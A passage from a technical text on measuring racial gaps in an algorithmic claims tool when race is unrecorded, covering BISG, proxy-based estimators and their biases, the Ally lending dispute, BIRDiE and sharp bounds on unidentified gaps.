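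1. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau list, which gives the racial make-up of everyone with that name. This is P(group | surname). The list covers surnames with at least 100 bearers.
2. Find the census area that contains the address, and work out what share of each group's national population lives there. This is P(area | group).
3. For each group, multiply the two numbers.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

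BISG treats P(group | surname, area) as proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group). Bayes' rule requires the second factor to be P(area | group, surname), the share of group members with that surname who live in the area. The census tables do not provide this share, so BISG uses the share for the whole group, which is correct if surname and area are independent within each group.

Suppose 30% of people with a claimant's surname are Black and 70% are white. The claimant lives in an area that contains 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents.

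| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| P(group \| surname) | 30% | 70% |
| P(area \| group) | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| Product | 0.006% | 0.0035% |
| Probability | 63% | 37% |

The claimant has a 63% probability of being Black. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, the area has 8,000 Black and 10,000 white residents, so it is 44% Black. The result is higher than both the 44% for the area and the 30% for the surname because only 17% of the country is Black in this example. The surname and the area each make the claimant more likely to be Black than a random resident, so together they raise the probability further than either does alone. If the area instead had 0.005% of the country's Black residents and 0.02% of its white residents, the reverse of the shares here, the same surname would give a probability of about 10%.

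The independence assumption is never exactly true. Greengard and Gelman (2025), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, show that surnames and places are related within racial groups and that ignoring this biases the estimates for minorities. Relatives, for instance, often share a surname and live near one another. In the worked case, suppose Black people with this surname are half as likely to live in the area as Black people in general. The share of them living there is then 0.01% instead of 0.02%, and the probability that the person is Black falls from 63% to 46%.

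Many Filipino Americans, for example, have Spanish surnames such as Garcia, though most Americans called Garcia are Hispanic. Where nearly all the Asian residents are Filipino, an Asian resident is far more likely to be called Garcia than an Asian American elsewhere. BISG assumes that the area's Asian residents have the same mix of surnames as Asian Americans nationally, so it will underestimate the chance that a local Garcia is Asian.

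The census also describes residents, whereas an audit concerns claimants. The 63% probability of being Black applies to residents with this surname in this area. If the Black residents in that group are twice as likely as their white neighbours to claim the benefit, the probability for a claimant with the same name and address is 77%.

### How accurate the probabilities are

Researchers test BISG on records that contain a person's name, address and self-reported race. Health plans and mortgage lenders have such records, as do several southern states where voters give their race when they register.

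Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, introduced BISG and tested it on about 1.9 million members of a national health plan. The average correlation between BISG's probabilities and members' self-reported race or ethnicity was 0.76. The concordance statistic, which is the chance that a random person in a group receives a higher probability for that group than a random person outside it, was 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. BISG did much better than surname or address alone, but Native American and multiracial people were hard to identify.

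Those figures show that BISG ranks people well, but not that it can reliably sort them into groups. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, tested BISG on mortgage applications and counted someone as Black only if the probability was at least 80%. This rule identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. The study was commissioned by the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group that had reason to dislike the method, but the result is not surprising, because many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among white people, such as Smith and Johnson, and those who live in mixed areas rarely reach 80%.

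Probabilities of group membership can be well calibrated even if they identify individuals poorly. If 1,000 claimants each have a 63% probability of being Black and about 630 of them are, the probabilities are well calibrated, but an 80% cut-off would classify none of the claimants as Black. For an audit, calibration within the kinds of people it compares matters more than individual accuracy.

Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that BISG's errors are strongly related to people's circumstances. Members of minorities who live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas are the most likely to be misclassified as white. This matters for an audit of the claims tool because a claimant's neighbourhood may also affect the chance of a flag, in which case the proxy's errors can distort the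 measured gap between groups.

The mistakes also vary with the kind of name. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the inferences of several name-based tools with the gender and race or ethnicity that 19,924 scholars reported for themselves. The tools were wrong much more often for some groups than for others, so a tool with respectable overall accuracy can be nearly useless for a particular minority.

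An agency can test calibration on its own claimants by asking a random sample for their race. Suppose 200 claimants in the sample have an average estimated probability of 63% of being Black. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 126 of them should identify as Black. A count of 150, or 75%, would be too far off for chance to explain, and the agency would need to adjust the probabilities before using them. The sample can be far smaller than one meant to measure the gap directly, although non-response can bias both.

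LinkedIn estimates its members' race and ethnicity by combining BISG with a small sample of members' own answers. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which uses secure two-party computation and differential privacy to protect members during the calculation. Adding self-reports makes sense because LinkedIn's members are unlikely to resemble the general population of their neighbourhoods.

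### First names, census errors and language models

The most obvious improvement is to add the first name. Voicu's *Using First Name Information to Improve Race and Ethnicity Classification* (2018) multiplies the BISG product by P(first name | group). If 0.1% of Black people and 0.02% of white people have the claimant's first name, the odds of being Black become five times as high, and the probability rises from 63% to 90%. Voicu found that adding first names improved accuracy, particularly for Black people, who are the hardest of the large groups to identify by surname. The calculation assumes that first names are also independent of surname and area within each group. This is another approximation, because first names also vary with age and class.

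Zero counts in the census cause a different problem. If the census counted no Black residents in a small area, P(area | Black) is zero, so BISG gives everyone there a 0% chance of being Black, even someone with a surname whose bearers are 90% Black nationally. This estimate can be wrong because census counts contain mistakes and people move. *Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, 2022) treats the counts as uncertain, so a recorded zero lowers the probability without ruling the group out. It also adds first, middle and last names from the voter files of six southern states, because the census list omits many surnames, especially those of minorities. Both changes substantially improved accuracy, most of all for minorities.

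Greengard and Gelman address the independence assumption. They use voter files to find how common each surname is in each place, then scale the BISG estimates to match those totals, a technique called *raking*. They checked the results against the race that voters reported. Argyle and Barber instead feed BISG's estimates into a machine learning model along with facts about the person and the neighbourhood. This cut misclassification of non-white people by up to half. Such a model can learn patterns specific to one state's voters, so an agency elsewhere would have to test it again.

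Large language models can also be prompted to infer a person's likely race from their name. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2024) found that models with no special training for the task matched or outperformed purpose-built name classifiers. Language models may be particularly useful for rare names and for countries without an equivalent of the American surname list.

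Language models have some disadvantages for an audit, though. BISG's probabilities come from published counts that anyone can check, whereas a language model may return only a label, and any percentage it gives when asked may not be calibrated. Tests on well-known people can exaggerate its ability, because its training data may describe them. A vendor may also replace the model, which would make the audit impossible to repeat. Sending claimants' names to an outside company to infer their race is also the kind of disclosure Article 4a is meant to prevent. An agency that still wants to use a language model could run one on its own computers and check its estimates against the same random sample it would use for BISG.

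First names usually indicate sex, but names and addresses reveal little about disability or sexual orientation, so none of these methods helps with those traits. An auditor who wants to compare claimants by either one has to rely on self-report or linked records.

### Objections to inferring race

Some people think an organisation should not infer race at all, however accurately it can do so. One reason is consent. A claimant who left the question blank may have meant to keep the answer private, and inference overrides that choice. Wrong guesses also insult people by assigning them an identity they would reject.

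Another reason is the risk of misuse, because a file of racial probabilities built for an audit would also let someone steer advertisements away from Black neighbourhoods or pick out members of a minority for surveillance. Bogen warns that careless handling of demographic data has contributed to dangerous misuse, including human rights abuses. Better inference methods strengthen this objection, because a more accurate file is more useful to someone with bad intentions.

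The categories are also crude. The census surname list that BISG uses counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, and the federal government added a separate category for them only in 2024. If the claims tool wrongly flagged many people with Arabic names, a BISG audit could miss it because it would average their results with those of everyone else classified as white.

Defenders of inference reply that an audit needs totals, and that nobody has to act on a guess about a particular person. The agency can have a separate team calculate the probabilities, keep them out of the claim files and delete them after the audit. Meta adopted a limited version of this idea after a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements. It uses BISG, with added noise for privacy, to compare the estimated racial make-up of a housing advertisement's viewers with that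 of the people eligible to see it.

Refusing to infer race can leave discrimination hidden. US tax returns do not ask about race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) inferred it from names and addresses. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* estimated that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. A voluntary survey would have been unlikely to reveal this disparity, because people facing an audit have little reason to tell the government more about themselves.

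The tax example is a good answer to the objection from consent, at least when the results are only group totals. It does not address the worry about misuse, which depends on who holds the file and for how long. It also helps little with groups that the categories leave out. For those groups, an auditor might do better to start with interviews or complaints, which can reveal a pattern that no existing category captures.

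Bogen describes an option that needs only claimants' addresses and assigns no race to individuals. The agency could compare claims from mostly Black postcodes with claims from mostly white ones and report the result as a difference between places. But this doesn't directly measure the difference between Black and white claimants. If the tool treats Black claimants badly wherever they live, white residents of mostly Black areas and Black residents of mostly white areas will dilute the difference. If it treats everyone in poor districts badly, the comparison may show a large gap even when Black and white neighbours fare alike.

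## Estimating gaps from inferred membership

BISG and similar methods assign each claimant a probability of belonging to group B. An auditor then combines those probabilities with the tool's decisions to estimate a gap. Auditors do this in several ways, and the estimates can differ widely even when every probability is correct.

### Three estimators on the same claims

This example uses only error-free claims, because the false positive rate is calculated from those alone. The claims come from two neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood is the only evidence of a claimant's group.

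| Neighbourhood | Error-free claims | Share in group B | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| South | 1,000 | 80% | 40% |

A claimant in North has a 20% probability of being in group B, and a claimant in South has an 80% probability.

The *thresholded estimator* assigns each person to a group if the proxy's probability for that group reaches a cut-off, then compares the assigned groups. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone in North counts as group A and everyone in South as group B. The false positive rates are 10% and 40%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. With a higher cut-off, some people may not reach it for either group, and the auditor drops them.

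The *weighted estimator* counts each person in both groups, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each. A flagged claim from North adds 0.2 to group B's flags and 0.8 to group A's. Group B's rate is (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 400)/(0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1,000), or 34%. The same calculation gives 16% for group A, so the gap is 18 points.

The *linear estimator* regresses the decision on the probability of being in group B, and the slope is the estimated gap. From North to South, the probability rises by 60 points and the share flagged rises by 30, so the slope is 0.5. Extending the line gives a rate of 0% for someone certain to be in group A and 50% for someone certain to be in group B, a gap of 50 points.

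The right answer depends on how the tool treats the two groups *within* each neighbourhood, which the auditor cannot see. Here are three possibilities:

| How the tool behaves | North, A | North, B | South, A | South, B | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 18 |
| Neighbourhood and group both matter | 8% | 18% | 32% | 42% | 24.4 |
| Only the group matters | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 |

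Every row produces 100 flags in North and 400 in South, so the auditor's data look the same in every row. In the middle row, the tool flags 36 group B claims in North and 336 in South, which is 37.2% of the group's 1,000 claims. It flags 64 group A claims in each neighbourhood, which is 12.8% of that group's claims. The weighted estimator is right if flagging depends only on neighbourhood, the linear estimator is right if it depends only on group, and all three estimators are wrong if it depends on both.

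Collecting more claims would not help, and a confidence interval can make the problem worse by suggesting precision. The ordinary 95% interval around the thresholded estimate runs from 26.4 to 33.6 points and excludes all three true gaps. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, studied the effect of replacing probabilities with the most likely label. In the main simulation, the resulting interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

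### The bias formulas

The weighted and linear estimators each have a single source of error, which makes them easier to reason about than thresholding. Let B be 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A, and let b be the proxy probability. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, proved that with unlimited data, and with everything calculated among error-free claims:

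weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Ŷ, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(Ŷ, b | B)] / Var(b)

Cov(Ŷ, B | b) compares people with the same proxy probability and is positive if the tool flags group B members more often than group A members. Cov(Ŷ, b | B) compares people in the same group and is positive if the tool flags those with a higher proxy probability more often. E is the average over all error-free claims.

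The formulas can be checked on the case where neighbourhood and group both matter. For the weighted estimator:

- In each neighbourhood, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.016, because the groups split 20 to 80 and their flag rates differ by 10 points.
- Half of the 2,000 claims belong to group B, so Var(B) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The bias is 0.016/0.25, or 6.4 points, and 24.4 − 6.4 = 18.

For the linear estimator:

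- Each group splits 80 to 20 between the neighbourhoods. The probabilities there differ by 0.6 and the group's flag rates by 24 points, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.02304.
- The probabilities are 0.3 above or below their average of 0.5, so Var(b) is 0.09.
- The bias is 0.02304/0.09, or 25.6 points, and 24.4 + 25.6 = 50.

If only the neighbourhood matters, the first covariance is zero and the weighted estimate is exact, while the linear estimate is 32 points too high. When both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates, so an auditor can report them as a range.

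Thresholding makes two errors that bias the estimated gap in opposite directions. First, it mixes the groups, because a fifth of the people it labels B are really in group A, and a fifth of those it labels A are really in group B. If only the group mattered, this would shrink the gap from 50 points to 30. Second, the labels follow the neighbourhoods, so the estimate counts the whole difference between North and South as a difference between the groups, which would inflate the gap from 18 points to 30 if only the neighbourhood mattered.

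If the tool flags group B members d percentage points more often than their group A neighbours in both places, the true gap is 18 + 0.64d, but the thresholded estimate is always 30. The estimate is too high when d is below about 19 and too low when d is above that.

### Accuracy is a poor guide

In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) used census records to test whether a proxy that identifies people more accurately gives a better estimate of the gap. They trained several classifiers to guess a person's sex, then used the guesses to estimate the true positive rate gap of a separate model that predicted income. The actual gap was 11.5 points.

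| Classifier used to guess sex | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate classifier gave the closest estimate of the gap. The support vector machine was slightly more accurate than the neural network, but its error in estimating the gap was about seven times as large. This error depends on which people a classifier gets wrong and how the audited model treats them.

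A classifier that infers group membership equally accurately for both groups does not always give the best estimate of the gap. Awasthi and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which, among people with the same group and true outcome, the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the audited model's decisions. They found that the best classifier sometimes has the most unequal errors. Suppose there are 100 error-free claims from each group, and the classifier mislabels 40 of the 200 people. If it mislabels 20 from each group, the measured gap is 60% of the true one. If all 40 are group B members labelled as A, everyone labelled B is in group B, and the measured gap is 71% of the true one.

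### A trap specific to error rates

The formulas above require b to be correct *among error-free claims*. BISG gives the same probability for everyone with a given surname in a given area, and that probability can be wrong for error-free claims even if it is correct overall.

In an area with 100 claims from each group, a perfectly calibrated proxy gives every claimant a 50% probability of being in group B. If 20% of group A's claims and 40% of group B's contain errors, the error-free claims include 80 from group A and 60 from group B, so group B's share is 43%. The claims with errors include 20 from group A and 40 from group B, so group B's share is 67%. The 50% probability is therefore too high for estimating false positive rates, which use only error-free claims, and too low for estimating true positive rates, which use only claims with errors.

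The error in the estimate is sometimes small. If the base rates were 20% and 40% in both North and South, a proxy calibrated on all claims would give probabilities of 25% and 84%, and the weighted estimate would be 17.9 points instead of 18. The two distortions nearly cancel because they have the same direction and the same cause in both places, but they cancel less well when the difference in base rates varies by area. If the groups had equal base rates in North but 20% and 60% in South, the weighted estimate would be 20.8 points, and the linear estimate would fall from 50 to 43.5.

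*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) shows that a correct group probability based on the same features as the decisions is good enough for estimating error rates if group and true outcome are independent given those features. This condition holds, for example, if the features determine the true outcome. It fails if claimants with the same recorded features have different chances of an error depending on their group. Estimating selection rates does not require this condition.

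This matters even for an auditor who has all the tool's inputs. If the proxy uses every input, two people with the same inputs always get the same decision, so the weighted estimator misses no difference within a level of the proxy. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that this makes the estimator unbiased for the selection rate gap. For the false positive rate gap, the auditor also needs membership probabilities that are correct among error-free claims. The auditor should therefore run the calibration test on a random sample, separately for claims with and without errors.

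### How the estimators did on mortgage data

Because mortgage lenders record applicants' race, researchers can estimate a gap from a proxy and compare it with the gap calculated from recorded race. Chen and colleagues did this with about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit surnames, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. They measured the gap in approval rates, which is a selection rate gap, but the same reasoning applies to error rates.

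Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. It estimated the white approval rate well but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates, because it mainly counted Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated. Lenders approved these applicants less often than those living elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

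As the cut-off rose from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants the method dropped rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. To see why, suppose the city in the claims example has two more neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 error-free claims. One is 40% group B, with 20% of claims flagged, and the other is 60% group B, with 30% flagged. If a claim's chance of being flagged depends only on its neighbourhood, the true gap across all four is 10 points. A 50% cut-off assigns two neighbourhoods to each group and gives a gap of 20 points. A 75% cut-off drops the two mixed neighbourhoods, keeps the two extremes and gives a gap of 30 points.

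Even so, a low cut-off is not safe. In the mortgage data, the error was smaller at 50% because differences across tracts inflated the gap, differences within tracts shrank it, and the two partly cancelled out. There is no reason to expect this in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were more likely to live in mixed areas, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap, while weighting understated it only slightly.

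Weighting can also overstate a gap. In one of Chen and colleagues' invented examples, a lender approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in a rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in a poor one. Group A's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher, because most of group A lives in the rich neighbourhood and most of group B in the poor one. Thresholding gives a gap of 46 points. Weighting gives about 18, which is also too high, because group B members are approved more often than group A members in the same neighbourhood.

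### The dispute over Ally

The 2013 case against the car lender Ally relied on BISG and made these statistical questions politically controversial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department alleged that Ally's loan pricing discriminated against minority borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for consumers. Similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed by 2016.

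Critics argued that inferred race was too unreliable to support such large payments. A 2015 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee used the phrase "junk science" in its title. The critics had some evidence from mortgage data, where researchers could check estimated disparities against self-reported race. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018) both found that analyses using BISG tended to overstate disparities in that data.

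Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, cite a study by Greenwald and colleagues of small-business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio. In that study, by contrast, weighting with BISG gave a smaller approval gap (1.4 points) than using race probabilities based on images (2.3 points).

Fisher and colleagues note that the bureau's 2014 paper on its proxy did not explain how it turned probabilities into disparities, so it is also unclear which estimator the criticism should address. Zhang assumed that the bureau put the probabilities directly into a regression, which is the linear estimator with other variables added. If so, tests of thresholding have little bearing on the Ally figures. The relevant question would be whether loan prices varied with a borrower's surname or neighbourhood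 for reasons other than race.

In a simulation by Pace (2021), which Fisher and colleagues describe, regression on the BISG probabilities estimated the disparity correctly when a lender charged a fee directly because of race. But the estimate was materially biased when the fee depended on the median income of the borrower's neighbourhood. The method is therefore more trustworthy for measuring direct discrimination than for measuring the effect of a neutral rule based on location.

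The critics were right that BISG can exaggerate gaps, but a bias found on mortgages does not necessarily apply to car loans, because its size depends on how each lender treats people of different races who live in the same area. Comparing the proxy with self-reported race from a random sample of Ally's own borrowers would have been a stronger test.

### Regression audits with proxy race

Xin and colleagues examined the kind of analysis that insurance regulators are now considering, in which an analyst labels each person with their most likely race and uses the labels in a regression. They linked about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is public, to average monthly car insurance premiums for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postcode. The labels, inferred from first names as well as surnames and addresses, were right for 81% of voters.

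The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than white voters. For the "mixing alone" column, Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average implied by their self-reported race, then compared people by proxy label. Any change from the self-reported column is therefore due to mislabelling alone.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
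| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing shrinks every disparity, as the theory predicts. Black voters make up 74% of the people labelled Black and 11% of those labelled white, a difference of 63 points. That difference alone should shrink the $2.66 disparity to about $1.68, close to the $1.71 in the table.

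Xin and colleagues emphasise this shrinkage, but an auditor would run the regression in the last column, which overstates the Black–white disparity by 29%. The proxy still overstated the disparity after adjustment for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, giving $2.27 compared with $1.74 for self-reported race.

This happens because the proxy's mistakes follow geography. The proxy is more likely to assign people to the locally dominant group, and its mistakes remained correlated with premiums after Xin and colleagues adjusted for postcodes' racial make-up and economic conditions. Their data also favours this result because they built it so that premiums depend only on postcode, age and sex, and neighbours of the same age and sex therefore pay the same whatever their race. This resembles the version of the claims example in which only the neighbourhood matters and thresholding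 exaggerates the gap.

Voter registration data from the same state give the opposite result. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, used a random sample of one million North Carolina voters to estimate how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than white voters do. The true gap was 54.6 points. Labelling each voter with the most likely race gave an estimate of 32.5 points, and weighting gave 24.1.

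Party registration differs sharply by race even among neighbours, so assigning people to the wrong group hides much of the gap. Insurance premiums in the linked data differ mainly between places, so group labels that depend on location exaggerate the gap. An auditor can ask which case a tool resembles. A claims tool that relies heavily on the district is more like the premiums, while one that relies on work history or immigration paperwork, which may differ between groups on the same street, could be more like party registration.

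### Using surnames within a neighbourhood

McCartan and colleagues also propose a better estimator. The weighted estimator assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome, given a person's surname, address and other recorded features. Their estimator instead assumes that *surname* is unrelated to the outcome, given race, address and other features. Under this assumption, white voters called Smith and Thomas who live in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats, but Black and white voters called Smith can differ.

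The assumption makes surnames useful because they vary within a neighbourhood. Suppose the auditor divides the error-free claims in North and South by whether the claimant's surname is less or more common in group B:

| Neighbourhood and surname | Error-free claims | Share in group B | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, less common in B | 800 | 10% | 9% |
| North, more common in B | 200 | 60% | 14% |
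| South, less common in B | 200 | 40% | 36% |
| South, more common in B | 800 | 90% | 41% |

The totals are the same as before. Within North, moving from one set of surnames to the other raises the probability of being in group B by 50 points and the share flagged by 5 points. The slope is 0.1, so group B's rate must be 10 points higher than group A's. Extending the line to probabilities of 0 and 1 gives 8% for group A and 18% for group B. The same calculation in South gives 32% and 42%. Weighting each group's rates by where its members live gives 12.8% for group A and 37.2% for group B, so the auditor recovers the true gap of 24.4 points. If only the neighbourhood mattered, the auditor would find the same flag rate for both sets of surnames within each neighbourhood.

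In practice, many neighbourhoods have few claims, and separate regressions can give impossible results such as negative rates. McCartan and colleagues therefore use the statistical model BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which keeps rates between 0 and 100% and can share information between areas. The model starts with estimated rates and uses each person's outcome to update the probability that they belong to each group. It then recalculates the rates with the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the rates settle. Among flagged claimants in North, for example, the update would raise the average probability of being in group B from 20% to 36%.

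On the voter data, BIRDiE estimated the registration gap at 48.5 points, much closer to the true gap of 54.6 than the other methods' estimates. More precise addresses improved its results only slightly.

The method can also estimate error rates while avoiding the problem described above. An auditor would first estimate how often each group's claims are error-free, use those estimates to update each person's membership probabilities, and then estimate how often the tool flags each group's error-free claims. This requires that neither errors nor flags depend on surname, given race, place and the other features. McCartan and colleagues tested the idea by estimating party registration separately for people who did and did not vote in 2020. The method misplaced about 5% of the distribution, compared with 15% for thresholding and 20% for weighting.

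The assumption fails if names affect the decisions of people or programs. For example, a caseworker might distrust a foreign surname. It also fails when a broad category combines groups whose surnames and error rates differ. If Vietnamese and Indian claimants have different error rates, their surnames will predict flags even among Asian claimants in the same area.

A partial check is to sort surnames by likely national origin and refit the model with those groups included. On the voter data, this changed estimated registration rates by 1 point on average and by 3.6 points at most. The check cannot detect discrimination between names within the same origin group. Weighting may be the better choice where an official sees only a name and address, because the proxy then contains the same clues to race that the official sees.

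Fisher and two colleagues at the company Stratyfy make a similar argument for the linear estimator. The estimator works if surname and place affect the outcome only through race, but place often affects it in other ways. They suggest basing the probabilities on surname alone, which makes the estimates less precise but removes one source of bias. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage applications from Los Angeles, their approach reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 points to 2.2. The test changed both the estimator and the starting probabilities, so it does not show how much each contributed.

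Researchers already use BIRDiE as a standard for testing other proxies. *ℓBISG* (2026) presents a version of BISG that does not need the usual table of surname frequencies by race. The paper uses BIRDiE to estimate disparities in the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, and also applies its approach to religious sect in Lebanon. According to the paper, BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible than the weighted estimator's.

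### Training a proxy to keep gaps accurate

Diana and colleagues change how the proxy is trained. One organisation, whose data include people's groups, builds a proxy for organisations whose data don't. It trains the proxy to produce the right group totals among the people for whom a model makes mistakes, rather than to predict each person's group as accurately as possible, as is usual. For a false positive rate, the proxy's probabilities must add up to the true number of group B members both among all error-free claims and among the error-free claims that the tool flags.

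When neighbourhood and group both matter, 36 of North's 100 wrongly flagged claims and 336 of South's 400 come from group B. A proxy based only on neighbourhood would imply 20 and 320. A proxy that met Diana and colleagues' requirement could give flagged claimants an average probability of belonging to group B of 36% in North and 84% in South, and give unflagged claimants lower probabilities. The ordinary weighted estimator would then return the correct rates, 37.2% and 12.8%, even though nobody could say with confidence which flagged claimants in North belonged to group B.

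A proxy that is accurate for only one model would have limited use, so the method requires it to give correct totals for every model in a large class, a property called *multiaccuracy*. For error rates, which people a model gets wrong also depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. Diana and colleagues therefore train the proxy either on a sample of prediction tasks like those it will be used for or on a whole family of possible tasks. Other organisations can then use the proxy to audit models and to train models that satisfy a fairness criterion.

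The method needs training data that include group membership, and an agency with such data for its own claimants could measure the gap directly. A trained proxy is more useful when the labelled sample is small compared with the number of claims, or when many organisations want to audit different tools. Its guarantee applies only to people like those in the training data, so an agency elsewhere would have to test the proxy again on a sample with enough wrongly flagged claimants to check the totals.

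## Bounding a gap the data cannot fix

An auditor who has only the flags and group shares for North and South cannot tell whether the claims tool's true gap is 18, 24.4 or 50 points. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this ambiguity is usual when group membership is missing, and worked out the full range of gaps that such data allow.

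### Three totals and four unknown counts

They assume the auditor has two datasets. One contains decisions, true outcomes and proxies such as surname and address. The other, typically a census, contains group membership and the same proxies. No identifier links people across the two, so the auditor never sees both the decision and the group for the same person.

For the error-free claims in North, the auditor has the totals in this table but none of the four counts inside it.

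| North | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | ? | ? | 100 |
| Not flagged | ? | ? | 900 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The totals give only three independent facts, because the row totals and the column totals must both add up to 1,000. The table has four unknown counts, so one is free to vary. If none of the flagged claims come from group B, then group A has 100 flagged and 700 unflagged claims, and group B has 200 unflagged claims. If 36 flagged claims come from group B, then group A has 64 flagged and 736 unflagged claims, and group B has 164 unflagged claims. Both tables fit the data perfectly, and a larger sample would only measure the same totals more precisely. South also has one free count.

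Kallus and colleagues proved that the selection rate gap, both error-rate gaps and both predictive value gaps are generally not identified from data of this kind. There are three exceptions:

- *The proxies reveal the group.* If everyone in North belonged to group A and everyone in South to group B, the auditor could fill in both tables.
- *The proxies reveal the decision*, and for error rates and predictive values the true outcome as well. If the tool flagged every error-free claim in South and none in North, the false positive rates would have to be 80% for group B and 20% for group A.
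- *The auditor makes a strong assumption*, namely that decisions and outcomes are unrelated to group among people with the same proxies. This makes the weighted estimate correct.

Kallus and colleagues consider the third exception unrealistic in most audits, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that connects a person's group with the decision.

### The range for the claims tool

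The totals still rule out many gaps. In South, 800 of the 1,000 error-free claims come from group B, and the tool flagged 400 of the 1,000. Only 200 of these claims come from group A, so at least 200 of the flagged claims must have come from group B. In general, if a share g of the people with some proxy value belong to group B and the tool flags a share r of all people with that value, the share who are both in group B and flagged lies between max(0, g + r − 1) and min(g, r). These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

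| Error-free claims | North | South | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group B | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Flagged and from group B, at least | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and from group B, at most | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Group B's false positive rate is therefore between 20% and 50%. Group A receives the rest of the 500 flags, so its rate is 30% when group B's is 20%, and 0% when group B's is 50%. The gap, group B's rate minus group A's, is between −10 and +50 points.

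These bounds are *sharp*, which means every gap inside the range is consistent with the data and no gap outside it is. The tool would produce the gap of −10 only if it flagged every honest group A claimant in South and no group B claimant in North. Few auditors would find that plausible, but ruling it out would take other information.

Sampling error adds little to this range. If the group shares are exact and the auditor has these 2,000 error-free claims, the 95% margin at each end is about 3.6 points, which widens the range to roughly −14 to +54. Ten times as many claims would narrow it to −11 to +51. An auditor who reported only a confidence interval around one estimate would account for sampling error but omit the larger uncertainty.

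The range also assumes that the auditor knows each group's share of the *error-free* claims, but a census can at best supply shares of all claimants. Suppose each neighbourhood also has 250 claims with errors, and the auditor knows only that group B makes up 20% of all 1,250 claims in North and 80% of those in South. The auditor must then allow for different splits of the claims with errors between the groups, and these splits change the denominators of the false positive rates as well as the numerators.

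| | Group B's rate | Group A's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest gap | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | −20 |
| Highest gap | 500 of 850 (58.8%) | 0 of 1,150 (0%) | +58.8 |

The bounds for predictive values have the same difficulty, because a census does not show the groups' shares of the flagged claims.

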